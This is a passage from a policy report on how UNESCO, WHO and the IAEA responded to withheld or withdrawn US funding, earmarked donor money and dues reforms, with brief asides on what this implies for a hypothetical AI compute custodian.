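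Rejoining UNESCO in 2003 cost the United States little. *UNESCO Membership* (McHugh 2003) reports that the administration asked Congress for $71.4 million, which covered the last three months of 2003, all of 2004 and a one-time payment into UNESCO's working capital fund. The request included nothing for the nearly nineteen years the country had been out, because a state that leaves stops owing dues. When the United States stopped paying after 2011 but remained a member, it built up a debt.

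### Two laws and a vote

In April 1989 the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) applied to join UNESCO as a state. Within a year, in 1990, Congress passed a law barring money for the UN or any of its specialized agencies if it gave the PLO "the same standing as member states". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Palestine and UNESCO* points out that this law gave the president no power to waive the ban, even on national security grounds. A second law, for fiscal years 1994 and 1995, barred contributions to any UN-affiliated organization that admitted as a state a group without "the internationally recognized attributes of statehood".

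UNESCO's governing bodies kept postponing Palestine's application for membership for 22 years. On 31 October 2011, the General Conference, in which each member has one vote, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. The United States, which has no veto at UNESCO, voted against admission and immediately stopped paying its contributions.

Because the United States routinely paid late, it had not yet paid anything for 2011, and UNESCO lost a whole year of American dues with two months of the year left. The Congressional Research Service puts the gap at $72 million. SciDev.Net's *US funding freeze threatens UNESCO's science* puts it at $65 million, and the *Review of management and administration in the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2026), by Gaeimelwe Goitsemang of the UN system's inspection unit, puts it at about $75 million. UNESCO could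 not have closed the gap even by shutting down until January, because at its normal rate it would have spent only about $54 million in those two months.

The director-general, Irina Bokova, froze budgets until the end of the year and ordered a review of all activities. Officials told SciDev.Net that they could not travel and that departments could not sign new contracts.

For 2012 and 2013 UNESCO cut its spending by 29 per cent, from the planned $653 million to $465 million. The American share of the budget was 22 per cent, about $144 million, so part of the cut beyond that probably went towards the 2011 shortfall. (Public Finance Focus' *Cash-strapped Unesco agrees ‘road map’ for year* (2012) put the reduced budget lower, at $435 million.) Under the road map that members agreed in March 2012, UNESCO kept a long list of priorities despite the cut: Africa, gender equality, youth, small island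 states, and countries recovering from conflict or disaster.

### How the staff coped

Bokova opened an emergency fund, and Gabon announced the first gift, of $2 million. Turkey's $5 million brought the fund to $25.2 million, with another $20 million pledged, according to ReliefWeb's *Turkey announces $5 million donation to UNESCO*. By late 2013 the fund had received $75.1 million, which replaced about 40 per cent of the cut. No donor was obliged to give again, and Koven reported from Paris that Bokova told journalists such emergency money was not sustainable.

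Most of the savings came from leaving posts empty. UNESCO froze hiring for 386 positions, about 15 per cent of its staff. Of the 1,854 posts in the regular budget, 311 were vacant at the end of 2012, but the secretariat had abolished only a little over 40. It also cut staff travel by 73 per cent and spending on consultants by 70 per cent.

The education programme shows why empty posts mattered so much. Before the cut, it was to receive $57.7 million a year, with nearly $32 million for staff and about $25 million for activities. If it had taken a 29 per cent cut and kept all its staff, the money for activities would have fallen to about $9 million. A hiring freeze avoids this, but the jobs lost are then whichever ones people retire or resign from.

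*Reform efforts, synchronization failure, and international bureaucracy* (Eckhard, Patz and Schmidt, 2019) is the main study of these years. It draws on interviews with UNESCO and national officials and traces events from 2011 to 2013. Scholars of international relations usually credit or blame member states for reform, while scholars of administration look to the staff. At UNESCO, both member states and staff made serious attempts at reform, but they did not recognize the crisis at the same time or coordinate their responses, and the reforms failed or stayed limited. The study concludes that reform in a budget crisis requires states and staff to work together on the same problems at the same time.

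A single case cannot establish that in general, but it counts against the idea that a cash shortage automatically makes an organization more focused. A book chapter on the same crisis, *UNESCO: Between Sectoral Fragmentation and Budget Crisis*, finds that staff kept UNESCO running by sticking to budget routines. Those routines gave them little influence over how UNESCO spent its money, and the budget remained divided among sectors that had little to do with one another.

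Bokova told the Executive Board in September 2013 that UNESCO had balanced its books but no longer had the resources for its broad mission. In other words, the secretariat survived by doing somewhat less in nearly every area of its work.

### What the automatic cut-off achieved

The American laws worked as a threat that Washington could not take back. This can deter other governments before a vote, because a statute with no waiver makes the penalty close to certain, and they have less reason to test whether Washington might relent. The advantage disappears once the vote has gone ahead, because nobody has the authority to offer the money in exchange for anything.

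In its budget requests for 2013 and 2014, the Obama administration asked Congress for the power to waive the bans so that it could keep paying, but Congress did not grant it. Management reforms or new programmes at UNESCO would not have satisfied the laws. Only removing Palestine would have done so, and 107 governments had just voted to admit it. With the Kassebaum amendment, by contrast, Congress had settled for less than it first demanded.

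The penalty also fell on the wrong people. To replace the missing 22 per cent, the other members would have had to raise their dues by about 28 per cent, and they cut the budget instead. The governments that had voted to admit Palestine therefore lost very little, while the cuts mostly hurt the secretariat and the people who used its programmes.

Some of those programmes served American aims. Japan, for example, paid for UNESCO's literacy courses for Afghan soldiers, but the courses were managed by a UNESCO field office and an education institute that were both funded from the regular budget, which the United States had stopped paying into. The cost-cutting also prompted proposals to merge UNESCO's press freedom work into its culture programme. Press freedom had been one of the main American grievances in 1984.

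The United States lost influence too. In November 2013, because of its arrears, it lost its vote in the General Conference and its say in electing the next director-general, though it kept its seat and vote on the Executive Board. American law had created the debt, which grew by about $80 million a year. In October 2017 the Trump administration announced that it would leave at the end of 2018, and it listed "mounting arrears" among its reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* (2017).

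Defenders of the laws rest their case on the warning that the cut-off gave other agencies, rather than on reversing UNESCO's vote. In *Do Not Reward UNESCO for Granting the Palestine Authority Membership*, the Heritage Foundation reports that the Palestinians were ready to apply to more of the UN's specialized agencies until the United States cut off UNESCO's funding, after which those agencies and their members told them that an application was not welcome. The Foundation was arguing against a waiver, so it had a reason to favor this account.

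Later events mostly fit it, though. The UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, admitted Palestine in 2018, but the United States had left in the 1990s, so UNIDO had no American dues to lose. Palestine also joined the treaty against chemical weapons that year. Any state that joins the treaty becomes a member of the OPCW, so there was no vote that a threat could influence. The United States kept paying, probably because the OPCW works with the UN but is not a UN agency.

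The UN itself made Palestine a non-member observer state in November 2012, by 138 votes to 9. Because this was not full membership, it did not trigger the American funding ban. The ban does little to explain why the UN stopped short of full membership, since that required the Security Council's approval and the United States had promised a veto. But the vote suggests that many governments were willing to support Palestine in a form that cost the UN no money.

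The bans therefore probably did deter agencies that relied on American dues, both during the 22 years when UNESCO postponed the application and after they saw what happened to UNESCO. It is hard to be more confident, because applications that are never made leave little evidence. The wording of the laws also matters for an AI compute custodian. If the custodian were a UN agency open to all states, it could lose its largest payer overnight by admitting Palestine. A custodian outside the UN system, like the OPCW, might escape the ban.

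### The return of 2023 and the third exit

In December 2022, eleven years after the vote, Congress passed an act that let the president waive the UNESCO bans if that served the national interest. Palestine was still a member. The United States rejoined on 10 July 2023. According to Euronews' Arabic service, the Biden administration wanted to counter China, which had become UNESCO's largest payer while the United States was away.

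The United States promised to repay about $612 million in arrears for 2011 to 2018. For 2024, the administration asked Congress for $150 million to resume dues and start repaying the debt (Ozimek 2025). American dues are about $75 million a year, so roughly half of the request would have gone towards arrears. At that pace, repayment would have taken about eight years, or two presidential terms.

House Republicans complained in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Sec. Blinken Regarding Decision to Rejoin UNESCO* (2023) that the administration had rejoined without serious negotiations to reduce the debt. They had a precedent in the Helms-Biden law. But in 2023 it was the United States that wanted something, its seat back, and UNESCO had already adjusted to operating without American money.

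The new arrangement lasted two years. President Trump ordered a review of American membership in February 2025, received the report in May and gave notice on 22 July, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). The exit takes effect on 31 December 2026. The State Department objected to UNESCO's "divisive social and cultural causes" and its focus on the UN's development goals. The Washington Examiner's *State Department pulls UNESCO membership* reported that it also called the admission of Palestine "highly problematic". The 2011 vote was therefore still costing UNESCO money nearly fourteen years later, though it was now one of several reasons for the American withdrawal.

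UNESCO had about seventeen months' warning this time, compared with none in 2011. Its director-general, Audrey Azoulay, regretted the decision but had expected it. UNESCO said that day that it was not considering any layoffs.

A notice period is supposed to give an organization money as well as time, because a departing member owes dues until it leaves. UNESCO does not seem to be counting on that money. The *Update on the Programme & Budget 2026-2027* from the IOC, UNESCO's oceanographic commission, reports that the General Conference of November 2025 set a regular budget of $610 million for the two years. The spending plan is only $534.6 million, topped up with $31 million from surplus funds.

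These figures fit a yearly budget of about $342.7 million with American dues and $267.3 million without them. One year of each makes $610 million, and two years without American dues make $534.6 million. On paper, the $610 million total includes American dues for 2026 but not for 2027, when the United States will have left. The $534.6 million spending plan includes them for neither year.

Other members did not offer to fill the gap. Before the Conference, Britain, Argentina and the African group were among those that argued for zero growth, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board*.

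### Whether UNESCO is safer now

American dues make up an estimated 8 per cent of UNESCO's annual budget, according to Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO*. This is a share of everything UNESCO receives, including voluntary contributions, and is down from about 13 per cent in 2010–11. It is not comparable with the 22 per cent of 2011, which was the American share of assessed contributions alone. That share is still 22 per cent.

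The change comes from voluntary contributions. The table uses the budget figures in Goitsemang's review, in millions of dollars.

| Two-year budget | Assessed | Voluntary | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 653.0 | 462.8 | Paid for 2010, not for 2011 |
| 2012–13 | 653.0 | 540.8 | Member, not paying |
| 2014–15 | 653.0 | 402.4 | Member, not paying |
| 2016–17 | 667.0 | 392.0 | Member, not paying |
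| 2018–19 | 595.2 | 600.2 | Left at the end of 2018 |
| 2020–21 | 534.6 | 767.6 | Not a member |
| 2022–23 | 534.6 | 886.0 | Rejoined in July 2023 |
| 2024–25 | 685.4 | 1,089.7 | Member |

The assessed figures for 2012 to 2017 are too high because, as Eckhard and colleagues note, UNESCO drew up its official budget as if the United States were still paying. The voluntary column shows that diversification was slow. Donors gave more in 2012–13, at the start of the crisis, but by 2016–17 voluntary funding was 15 per cent below its pre-crisis level. It exceeded the assessed budget only in 2018–19. A secretariat that loses its largest payer may therefore have to wait six or seven years for other donors to make up the difference, if they ever do.

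The new money also comes with more conditions. According to Goitsemang, about 85 per cent of voluntary contributions are tightly earmarked. Donors therefore controlled the use of more than $900 million in 2024–25, well above the assessed budget. He found that donors' preferences had displaced priorities that members had agreed. Managers admitted that donor money was paying for staff and statutory work that dues should cover. Nearly half of UNESCO's personnel worked as consultants or on service contracts.

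Some of this rests on surveys and confidential interviews, which Goitsemang treats as evidence of perceptions, so the distortion of priorities is less certain than the budget figures. UNESCO's management attributed the pattern to restrictions that members and donors impose. UNESCO had tried to get funding with fewer restrictions through a structured dialogue with donors, but its own evaluators found that the dialogue had not reached its potential to attract substantial funding.

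Outside assessments of UNESCO differ. MOPAN (2025), a network of mostly donor governments that reviews international bodies, found strong overall progress since 2019, even though the regular budget had stayed flat for most of that time, but also found that money shortages had held back some management systems. Education experts quoted in Devex's *Has UNESCO lost its way* were harsher, warning that funding cuts, politics and competition were making UNESCO irrelevant in education, which is meant to be its main focus.

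Several donors would now have to withdraw at once to do as much damage to UNESCO's finances as one did in 2011. In 2020 the European Union gave $62.5 million of the $424.3 million in voluntary money, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO mobilizes higher voluntary funding during Covid-19 crisis*. That is about 15 per cent, which is smaller than the United States' share of the dues. But each of these donors can choose what its own money pays for, so donors can influence UNESCO's work more easily than before.

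UNESCO's dues, meanwhile, are becoming more dependent on China, which already pays about 19 per cent of them. If UNESCO rescales the remaining shares proportionally after the American exit, China's will rise to about a quarter, more than the United States pays today. *Here We Go Again*, from IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, argues that American disengagement made China's growing role in UNESCO possible.

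Voluntary money also does little for work that no donor has chosen to support. The oceanographic commission gets 3 per cent of the regular budget, so the spending plan for 2026–27 cuts its funding by 23 per cent, to $16.2 million. After the General Conference, the commission was still waiting to hear whether it would get another $1.5 million for ocean observations, data and tsunami protection.

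## The World Health Organization, earmarked money and the US withdrawal

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency in Geneva, relies on voluntary contributions even more heavily than UNESCO does. It sets medical standards, tracks outbreaks and helps countries respond to them. The World Health Assembly, where each member has one vote, meets every May and adopts budgets that each cover two years. In January 2025 the United States gave notice that it would leave. The legal dispute since then has been about unpaid dues, but WHO lost far more in voluntary contributions, which it had no right to demand.

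### From dues to donations

Dues made up 75 per cent of WHO's revenue in the early 1970s and make up about 10 per cent today, according to *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*, an article from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. Most figures for the years between come from *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization and the political economy* (Reddy, Mazhar and Lencucha, 2018), which reviews proposals for reforming WHO's finances.

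| Period | Share from dues |
|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 75% |
| 1990 | 46% |
| 2016–17 | 21% |
| 2018–19 | about 22% |
| 2020–21 | 16% |
| Mid-2020s | about 10% |

Some of these figures are shares of revenue and others of a planned budget, so the small differences at the bottom of the table mean little. The long decline is real, though, and members chose it by freezing dues in real terms in the early 1980s and then allowing no nominal growth from 1993.

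Members still let WHO expand, but nearly all the new money came from donors who could decide what it was for. If dues had stayed exactly flat in dollars after 1990, the fall in their share of WHO's income from 46 to 21 per cent would mean that total income grew to 2.2 times its earlier level and voluntary income more than tripled.

### The withholding of the 1980s

In 1977 WHO published its first list of essential medicines, the basic and mostly cheap drugs that every health service should have. American drug companies opposed WHO's work on the list. The People's Health Movement (2018), a network of health activists, reports that the United States paid only 20 per cent of its dues to all UN agencies in 1985, and that many observers connected this to the dispute over medicines. In *The World Health Organization and the Transition From "International" to "Global" Public Health*, the historians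 Brown, Cueto and Fee (2006) also attribute the shortfall partly to the essential drugs programme.

The programme faced hostility in Washington. In *Saving the World Health Organization from a Poison Pill*, written before a 1985 WHO conference on the use of medicines, the Heritage Foundation think tank accused the UN of campaigning against the pharmaceutical industry.

But the United States withheld money from the whole UN system, and most UN agencies had nothing to do with drugs. A 1986 Los Angeles Times editorial, *Endangering World Health*, described the withholding as "shock therapy" that had won large contributors more authority over the UN budget. After WHO agreed to consult major donors at every stage of drawing up its budget, the Reagan administration certified it for full American funding of about $75 million a year, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The World Health Assembly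 Should Get Back to Health*. The drug dispute may have made Congress more willing to withhold money, but WHO regained its eligibility without giving way on drugs, and it still updates the medicines list.

The figure of 20 per cent is also doubtful. The Kassebaum amendment capped the American contribution at 20 per cent of each agency's budget, which was four fifths of American dues at the time, and someone may have mistaken 20 per cent of the budget for 20 per cent of the dues. In May 1988 the United States still owed WHO $20 million for 1987 and $18 million for all earlier years, according to *Risking the World's Health* in the Los Angeles Times. If it withheld 80 per cent of its 1985 dues, it must have paid most of that money late.

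The withholding still left WHO short of money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shortchanging World Health*, WHO was missing $118 million in 1987. That is more than a year and a half of American dues at the 1988 rate. In 1989 WHO collected only 70 per cent of its dues. The American share was 25 per cent, so other members must have held money back too.

GAO, Congress's auditor, examined how WHO would absorb a $35 million cut caused by reduced American payments. WHO planned to spread the cut proportionally across headquarters and every region, and to suspend programmes that mattered least to the countries concerned or had not yet started. State Department officials told GAO that they could hardly tell whether programmes of special interest to the United States would suffer. The US government had never set priorities among the programmes funded by dues.

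By withholding money from WHO's regular budget, the United States weakened the organization's work across the board. In the same years, it gave money from its foreign aid funds to one programme it had chosen, WHO's AIDS programme, as a voluntary contribution.

### What the Gates Foundation's grants were for

The Gates Foundation, a private American charity, became WHO's second-largest source of money after the US government, and provided 9.5 per cent of WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023. In *Who's leading WHO?*, a 2025 study in BMJ Global Health, researchers at Queen Mary University of London used the foundation's grant records to show where its money went. They found 640 grants to WHO between 2000 and 2024, worth $5.5 billion.

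The table combines figures from CIDRAP and from *World Health Organization’s priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*, a summary by the publisher, BMJ Group. The categories overlap, so a polio vaccination project counts under polio, vaccines and infectious diseases.

| Purpose | Grants, in millions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | 4,500 | 82% |
| Polio | 3,200 | 58% |
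| Vaccine programmes and related projects | 2,900 | 53% |
| Mosquito-borne diseases, mostly malaria | 296.9 | 5.4% |
| Sexually transmitted infections, mostly HIV | 240.2 | 4.4% |
| Nutrition | 70.7 | 1.3% |
| Strengthening health systems | 37.4 | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | 11.8 | 0.2% |

Less than 1 per cent went to non-communicable diseases such as heart disease and diabetes, which cause 74 per cent of deaths worldwide. (Grants for cervical cancer and smoking add up to about 2 per cent, so the study probably counts them elsewhere.)

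These records show what one donor paid for, not what WHO would have done with unrestricted money, and a foundation has no duty to spread its grants evenly. The researchers accept that the foundation's choices do no harm when someone else funds the rest. But when no large donor wants to fund a subject, that leaves what they call a "pocket of poverty" in WHO's budget. About nine tenths of WHO's voluntary money is earmarked, so managers have little money available to fill such a gap.

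Older evidence suggests that donors pull WHO's spending away from the pattern of disease. *One step forward, one step sideways?*, a 2010 article on medical research in poor countries, reports that WHO's spending in Africa and the Western Pacific was heavily weighted towards infectious diseases, and that this was more true of voluntary money than of the regular budget. It also cites the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman, who compared grants from 42 major donors with the years of healthy life lost to each disease. From 1996 to 2003, donors spent almost $2,500 a year for each healthy year lost to polio and $0.58 for each one lost to acute respiratory infections.

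That comparison exaggerates the imbalance. People now lose few years of healthy life to polio because vaccination campaigns worked, and the disease would come back if they stopped. Eradication would also end the need for much of this spending. A donor could reasonably pay a lot to eradicate polio, although respiratory infections would still be badly underfunded.

Polio money also supported work that had little to do with polio. In parts of Africa and South Asia, staff on polio contracts helped with routine vaccination, measles campaigns and general disease surveillance, often from offices that the polio programme paid for. In Nigeria in 2014, polio staff helped trace contacts of Ebola patients. This arrangement tied part of WHO's basic field network to a programme that was meant to end, and members later had to plan how to keep those staff once polio money declined. In 2022 and 2023 the Gates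 Foundation provided 56.5 per cent of WHO's polio funding, so much of that network depended on the priorities of one private donor.

An AI compute custodian could have the same problem. If a donor's chip security project paid for the technicians who also checked permit applications, permits would slow down for everyone when the project ended.

### Trojan multilateralism

In a 2013 article, global health scholar Devi Sridhar and political economist Ngaire Woods gave critics of earmarking the term "Trojan multilateralism". On their account, a government that gives money to an international organization appears to support decisions made jointly by all members, but brings its own agenda into the organization through the conditions it attaches to the money.

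A large donor has one vote in the Assembly, like every other member, and may be outvoted on priorities. If it negotiates a grant directly with the secretariat instead, it can specify the disease, the countries and the results it wants, and decline to renew the grant if it is disappointed. Staff whose contracts depend on the renewal have good reason to keep the donor satisfied. Other members can object, but they would have to provide the money themselves.

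WHO's rules offer some protection. Its constitution lets it accept gifts only on conditions that fit its objectives and policies. Since the 2014–15 budget, the Assembly has also approved the whole budget, including the part that voluntary money pays for. But polio and health systems are both legitimate WHO objectives, so a donor can fund one and not the other. The approved budget limits what each programme may spend but does not supply the money, so members can approve a balanced plan that donors fund only in part.

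Only a few donors have this kind of influence. When Reddy and colleagues wrote, 20 contributors paid for 75 per cent of WHO's budget. In *Who pays for cooperation in global health?*, Clinton and Sridhar (2017) compared WHO with the World Bank and two large health funds and found that the United States, Britain and the Gates Foundation had an outsized financial role in three of the four.

Earmarking can also use up unrestricted money. WHO pays most of its administrative costs from dues and from a levy on voluntary contributions. If a donor's project needs $20 million of accounting, office space and management, and the levy brings in $10 million, dues have to cover the other $10 million. WHO is allowed to charge a levy of up to 35 per cent on such projects, but some scholars warn that donors would take their money to another organization if it raised the current rate.

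Donors reply that they earmark because they want results and do not trust WHO to deliver them with unrestricted money. Reddy and colleagues found this complaint throughout the literature they reviewed. Donors suspected mismanagement, WHO disclosed little about how its regional offices spent money, and outsiders could not easily tell what a general contribution had achieved. The results of a polio grant are easier to measure because vaccinations and cases can be counted. WHO itself told CIDRAP that its work with the Gates Foundation had saved millions of lives.

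This is a fair explanation of why donors earmark, and WHO caused some of the mistrust itself, but the explanation is less convincing as a defence of the overall result. Donors who fund what can be counted favour vaccines over work such as training nurses or improving a health ministry, whose benefits are harder to trace to one grant. A secretariat with little flexible money will also struggle to fix the management problems that donors complain about.

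The Queen Mary researchers mostly blame governments, which failed for four decades to raise dues in line with WHO's needs. A Gates Foundation spokesperson said much the same to CIDRAP, adding that the foundation hoped its share of WHO's funding would shrink as governments paid more. Margaret Chan, then WHO's director-general, complained in 2011 that members did not behave like shareholders. They kept giving WHO new tasks while refusing to pay higher dues.

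### The decision to raise dues

In 2022 members agreed to raise dues gradually until they cover half of WHO's base budget by 2030–31. The base budget pays for WHO's regular programmes but excludes most polio and emergency work. For 2026–27 it is $4.2 billion, out of a total of around $6.2 billion according to Undark (2025), so half of the base budget is about a third of the total.

Members raised dues by 20 per cent for 2024–25 and by another 20 per cent for 2026–27. The first increase raised the American bill from about $218 million for 2022–23 to $260.6 million for 2024–25.

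WHO usually describes the plan as raising dues from 16 per cent of the base budget in 2020–21 to 50 per cent, but the two percentages probably refer to different totals. If the United States paid 22 per cent of dues at WHO, as it does at the UN, its bill of $218 million implies total dues of about $990 million. That would be 16 per cent of roughly $6 billion, which is closer to WHO's whole budget than to its base budget. Part of the planned rise would then come from measuring dues against a smaller total.

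The Assembly also has to approve each increase separately, and members can stop the increases at any point. In February 2026 the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, urged them to continue. He wanted a WHO that was "no longer a contractor to the biggest donors", according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset*.

WHO held its first investment round in 2024 to improve the voluntary part of its income. In the round, it asked many donors to pledge at about the same time for several years ahead, so that it would know earlier what it could spend. It hoped to raise $7 billion for its work through 2028. Unlike higher dues, these pledges leave each donor free to decide whether to give and on what terms.

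### What WHO lost in 2025

President Trump signed the order to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order suspended payments and recalled American officials working at WHO (Cueto, 2025, *Crisis and uncertainty in global health*). WHO therefore lost contributions in kind as well as money.

In 2022–23 the United States paid WHO about $218 million in dues and $1.065 billion in voluntary, largely earmarked contributions, according to *The United States Withdrawal From the World Health Organization*. Voluntary contributions therefore made up 83 per cent of American support. Total American payments to WHO ranged from $163 million to $816 million a year over the decade before the withdrawal, and most of that variation must have come from voluntary contributions.

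Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* puts the organization's immediate funding gap at about $600 million through the end of 2025. Unpaid American dues account for at most $260.6 million of it.

The voluntary money had been concentrated in a few programmes. The United States paid for 75 per cent of WHO's work on HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases and about half of its tuberculosis work, and provided 34 per cent of its emergency funding, in 2024–25. USAID, the US foreign aid agency, had given WHO's tuberculosis programme $101 million over ten years, according to WHO (2022).

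Estimates of the American share of WHO's emergency funding vary considerably. *The Trump presidency*, a 2025 article on the effects of American policy on global health, puts it at 25 per cent for the emergency programme's core work and 20 per cent for its emergency response. WHO's emergencies chief, Chikwe Ihekweazu, said that the United States was not a major donor to the 2025 emergency appeal. At least some of these statements may be compatible, since they cover different periods and parts of the work.

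The increases in dues offset part of the loss. Two rises of 20 per cent lift total dues by 44 per cent. If the United States pays nothing and nobody takes over its 22 per cent, WHO collects 1.44 × 0.78, or about 1.12 times what it collected before the increases. On those assumptions, the other members' higher dues more than replace the missing American dues, before inflation, but they replace very little of the voluntary money. UN News, in a Hindi-language report from February 2026, quotes Tedros as telling members that WHO would be in a far worse position if they had not agreed to raise dues.

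The American exit also makes the 2030–31 target harder to reach. The table starts from dues of $990 million in 2022–23. It assumes that dues rise by 20 per cent with each two-year budget, that the base budget stays at $4.2 billion, and that the American share is 22 per cent and no other member takes it over.

| Two-year budget | Dues if the US pays | Share of base budget | Dues if it does not | Share of base budget |
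|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | $1.43 billion | 34% | $1.11 billion | 26% |
| 2030–31 | $2.05 billion | 49% | $1.60 billion | 38% |

With American dues, two more increases would roughly reach the target. Without them, the other members would also have to cover the American share.

These percentages can mislead because the share covered by dues rises when the budget shrinks, even if WHO collects no more money. WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, which raised the share covered by dues of $1.43 billion from 27 to 34 per cent.

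### Posts, programmes and new payers

WHO expected its staff to fall by 22 per cent, from 9,401 in January 2025 to 7,360 in June 2026. Headquarters and shared services were to lose 28 per cent, Africa 25 per cent and Europe 24 per cent. In early 2026 Tedros said that 1,241 posts had gone, and that another 1,162 staff had left or would leave through retirement, early retirement or a move elsewhere. The cuts were severe, but smaller than the loss of more than 40 per cent that *The Trump presidency* had predicted. WHO also merged its ten main programme divisions into three areas and closed its department for health and migration.

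Spending fell by less than staffing. WHO spent $3.429 billion on programmes in 2025, 9 per cent less than in 2024. Good returns on its investments helped it avoid a worse crisis. For 2026 it asked donors for $1 billion for health emergencies, a third less than the year before, according to The Business Times' *WHO cuts appeal for health emergencies by a third* (2026). Ihekweazu said that WHO would not withdraw completely from any crisis but would do less in each.

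By February 2026 WHO had secured about 85 per cent of the reduced base budget, and in May Tedros projected 90 per cent. (Swissinfo also gives a remaining shortfall of $1.05 billion. A tenth of the base budget is only $420 million, so the larger figure is either older or covers more than the base budget.)

A secretariat that is 85 or 90 per cent funded overall can still have serious gaps in particular areas. In February Tedros named emergency preparedness, drug-resistant infections and resilience to climate change as areas with such gaps. If donors have already funded the programmes they like, what remains unfunded is mostly work that few of them want to pay for.

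After the United States left, the Gates Foundation became WHO's largest single funder. The foundation and outside experts told Undark that it could not fill the gap. China became the largest payer of dues, but its voluntary contributions remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). China has promised WHO an additional $500 million between 2025 and 2030. Over five years, that is $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what the United States gave voluntarily in 2022 and 2023. Switzerland, WHO's host, pledged another $80 million over four years, while Germany and Britain cut their support for global health.

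WHO's largest payer therefore differs for each kind of money. China could put pressure on the regular budget by paying late, as it sometimes does at the UN. The Gates Foundation has no vote in the Assembly and owes no dues, but it can decide how much polio work WHO does.

### Whether the United States has left

WHO's constitution does not say how a member can leave. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress passed a resolution that reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that the country first met its financial obligations to WHO in full for the fiscal year. The United States was the only member with such an arrangement. Its year of notice ended on 22 January 2026, and by then it had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025.

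The American government says it has left, and many others treat the exit as complete. Reuters reported that the United States "officially left" on that date, and KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*, a guide from an American health policy organization, now puts the number of member states at 193, excluding the United States. Supporters of this view can argue that a state still owes its debts after it leaves, so WHO can pursue the money without keeping the state as a member. They can also argue that no one can make a government take part in an organization it has renounced.

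The other reading is that the United States is still a member because it has not met its own conditions for leaving. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, told Health Policy Watch that WHO had not accepted the withdrawal (*World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*). He said the secretariat had advised the Executive Board that the United States remains a member until it pays.

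The text favours Burci's reading. Without the 1948 resolution, the United States would have no express right to leave, and it can hardly rely on that right while ignoring the condition attached to it. The amount is still open to argument. The condition refers to a single fiscal year, so Washington could claim that it covers only the 2025 dues, about half of the $260.6 million.

The Executive Board, whose 34 members prepare the Assembly's decisions, took up the question in early February 2026. Israel supported the American decision, and the other members chose not to comment. The Board made no recommendation and left the matter to the Assembly in May, according to the Russian site Gazeta.ru. At the same meeting it unanimously recommended that the Assembly recognize Argentina's withdrawal. Argentina had not reserved a right to leave, so the Board was more willing to accept an exit that the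 rules did not mention than to rule on the American one, the only exit with agreed terms. Its members may have wanted to protect WHO's claim to the money or to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

Health Policy Watch reported that in May the Assembly moved to suspend American voting rights over the unpaid dues. Burci called this little-noticed technical step politically and legally consequential. An organization can suspend the voting rights only of a state it still considers a member, so the decision supports the view that the United States has not left. It also let the Assembly avoid ruling directly on the withdrawal.

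WHO gets no money soon under either reading. If the United States is still a member, it owes roughly $156 million more each year at the 2026–27 rate, and by the end of 2027 it would owe about $573 million in total. A future president could then resume participating without applying to join again, but would face a large bill, as happened at UNESCO. If the United States has left, the debt stays at $260.6 million.

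The 1948 condition gave WHO a good legal argument but no way to collect the dues. To enforce such a condition, an organization would need to hold something the departing member values, such as a deposit it could keep.

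## The International Atomic Energy Agency and voluntary money for nuclear inspections

The IAEA's inspections are closer to a custodian's work than anything UNESCO or WHO does. The Agency is based in Vienna and has 180 member states. It promotes civilian uses of nuclear technology and runs safeguards, the inspections and accounting checks meant to catch a state that diverts nuclear material to weapons. A finding against a state can lead to sanctions or help to justify an attack. Members' dues pay for most safeguards work, but members left almost a quarter of the 2026 safeguards plan to be funded by voluntary donations. Dues also arrived so late that in June the Agency had only enough cash to last until mid-August.

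In 2025 the Agency made nearly 3,000 inspections and other checks in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The regular budget for nuclear verification that year was €171.4 million.

### How members divide the cost of inspections

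Members owe the Agency about €439 million for 2026. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) divides this into €172.4 million for safeguards and €266.6 million for everything else, from reactor safety to cancer care. (Members pay part of the bill in dollars, and these totals count a dollar as a euro.)

The Agency then gives each member a base rate derived from its share of the UN budget. Because the two organizations have slightly different members, it rescales the UN shares to add up to 100 per cent. It sets the largest payer's rate at 25 per cent and leaves the 21 smallest payers at 0.001 per cent. It multiplies every other member's UN share by 74.979/77.944, or about 0.962.

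The United States is the largest payer. Its share is higher than the 22 per cent it pays at the UN, because the reduction that Congress obtained there in 2000 did not carry over to the Agency's base rate. Its bill from the Agency is about €110 million. Other members pay a slightly smaller share than they do at the UN.

Each member pays its base rate on the part of the budget that does not go to safeguards. On the safeguards part, 122 members are "shielded", meaning they are entitled to partial relief. The Agency has been phasing out this relief since the mid-2000s. It put the shielded members into four categories, with rates due to rise over 7, 12, 17 and 25 years. Only the fourth category still gets a discount, and its members pay 88 per cent of their base rate in 2026. If the timetable holds, that discount will end in about 2032.

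Another 26 members pay only their base rate, mostly because they joined after the phase-out had begun. The remaining 32 members, called "unshielded", pay their base rate plus the shortfall from the shielded members' discount.

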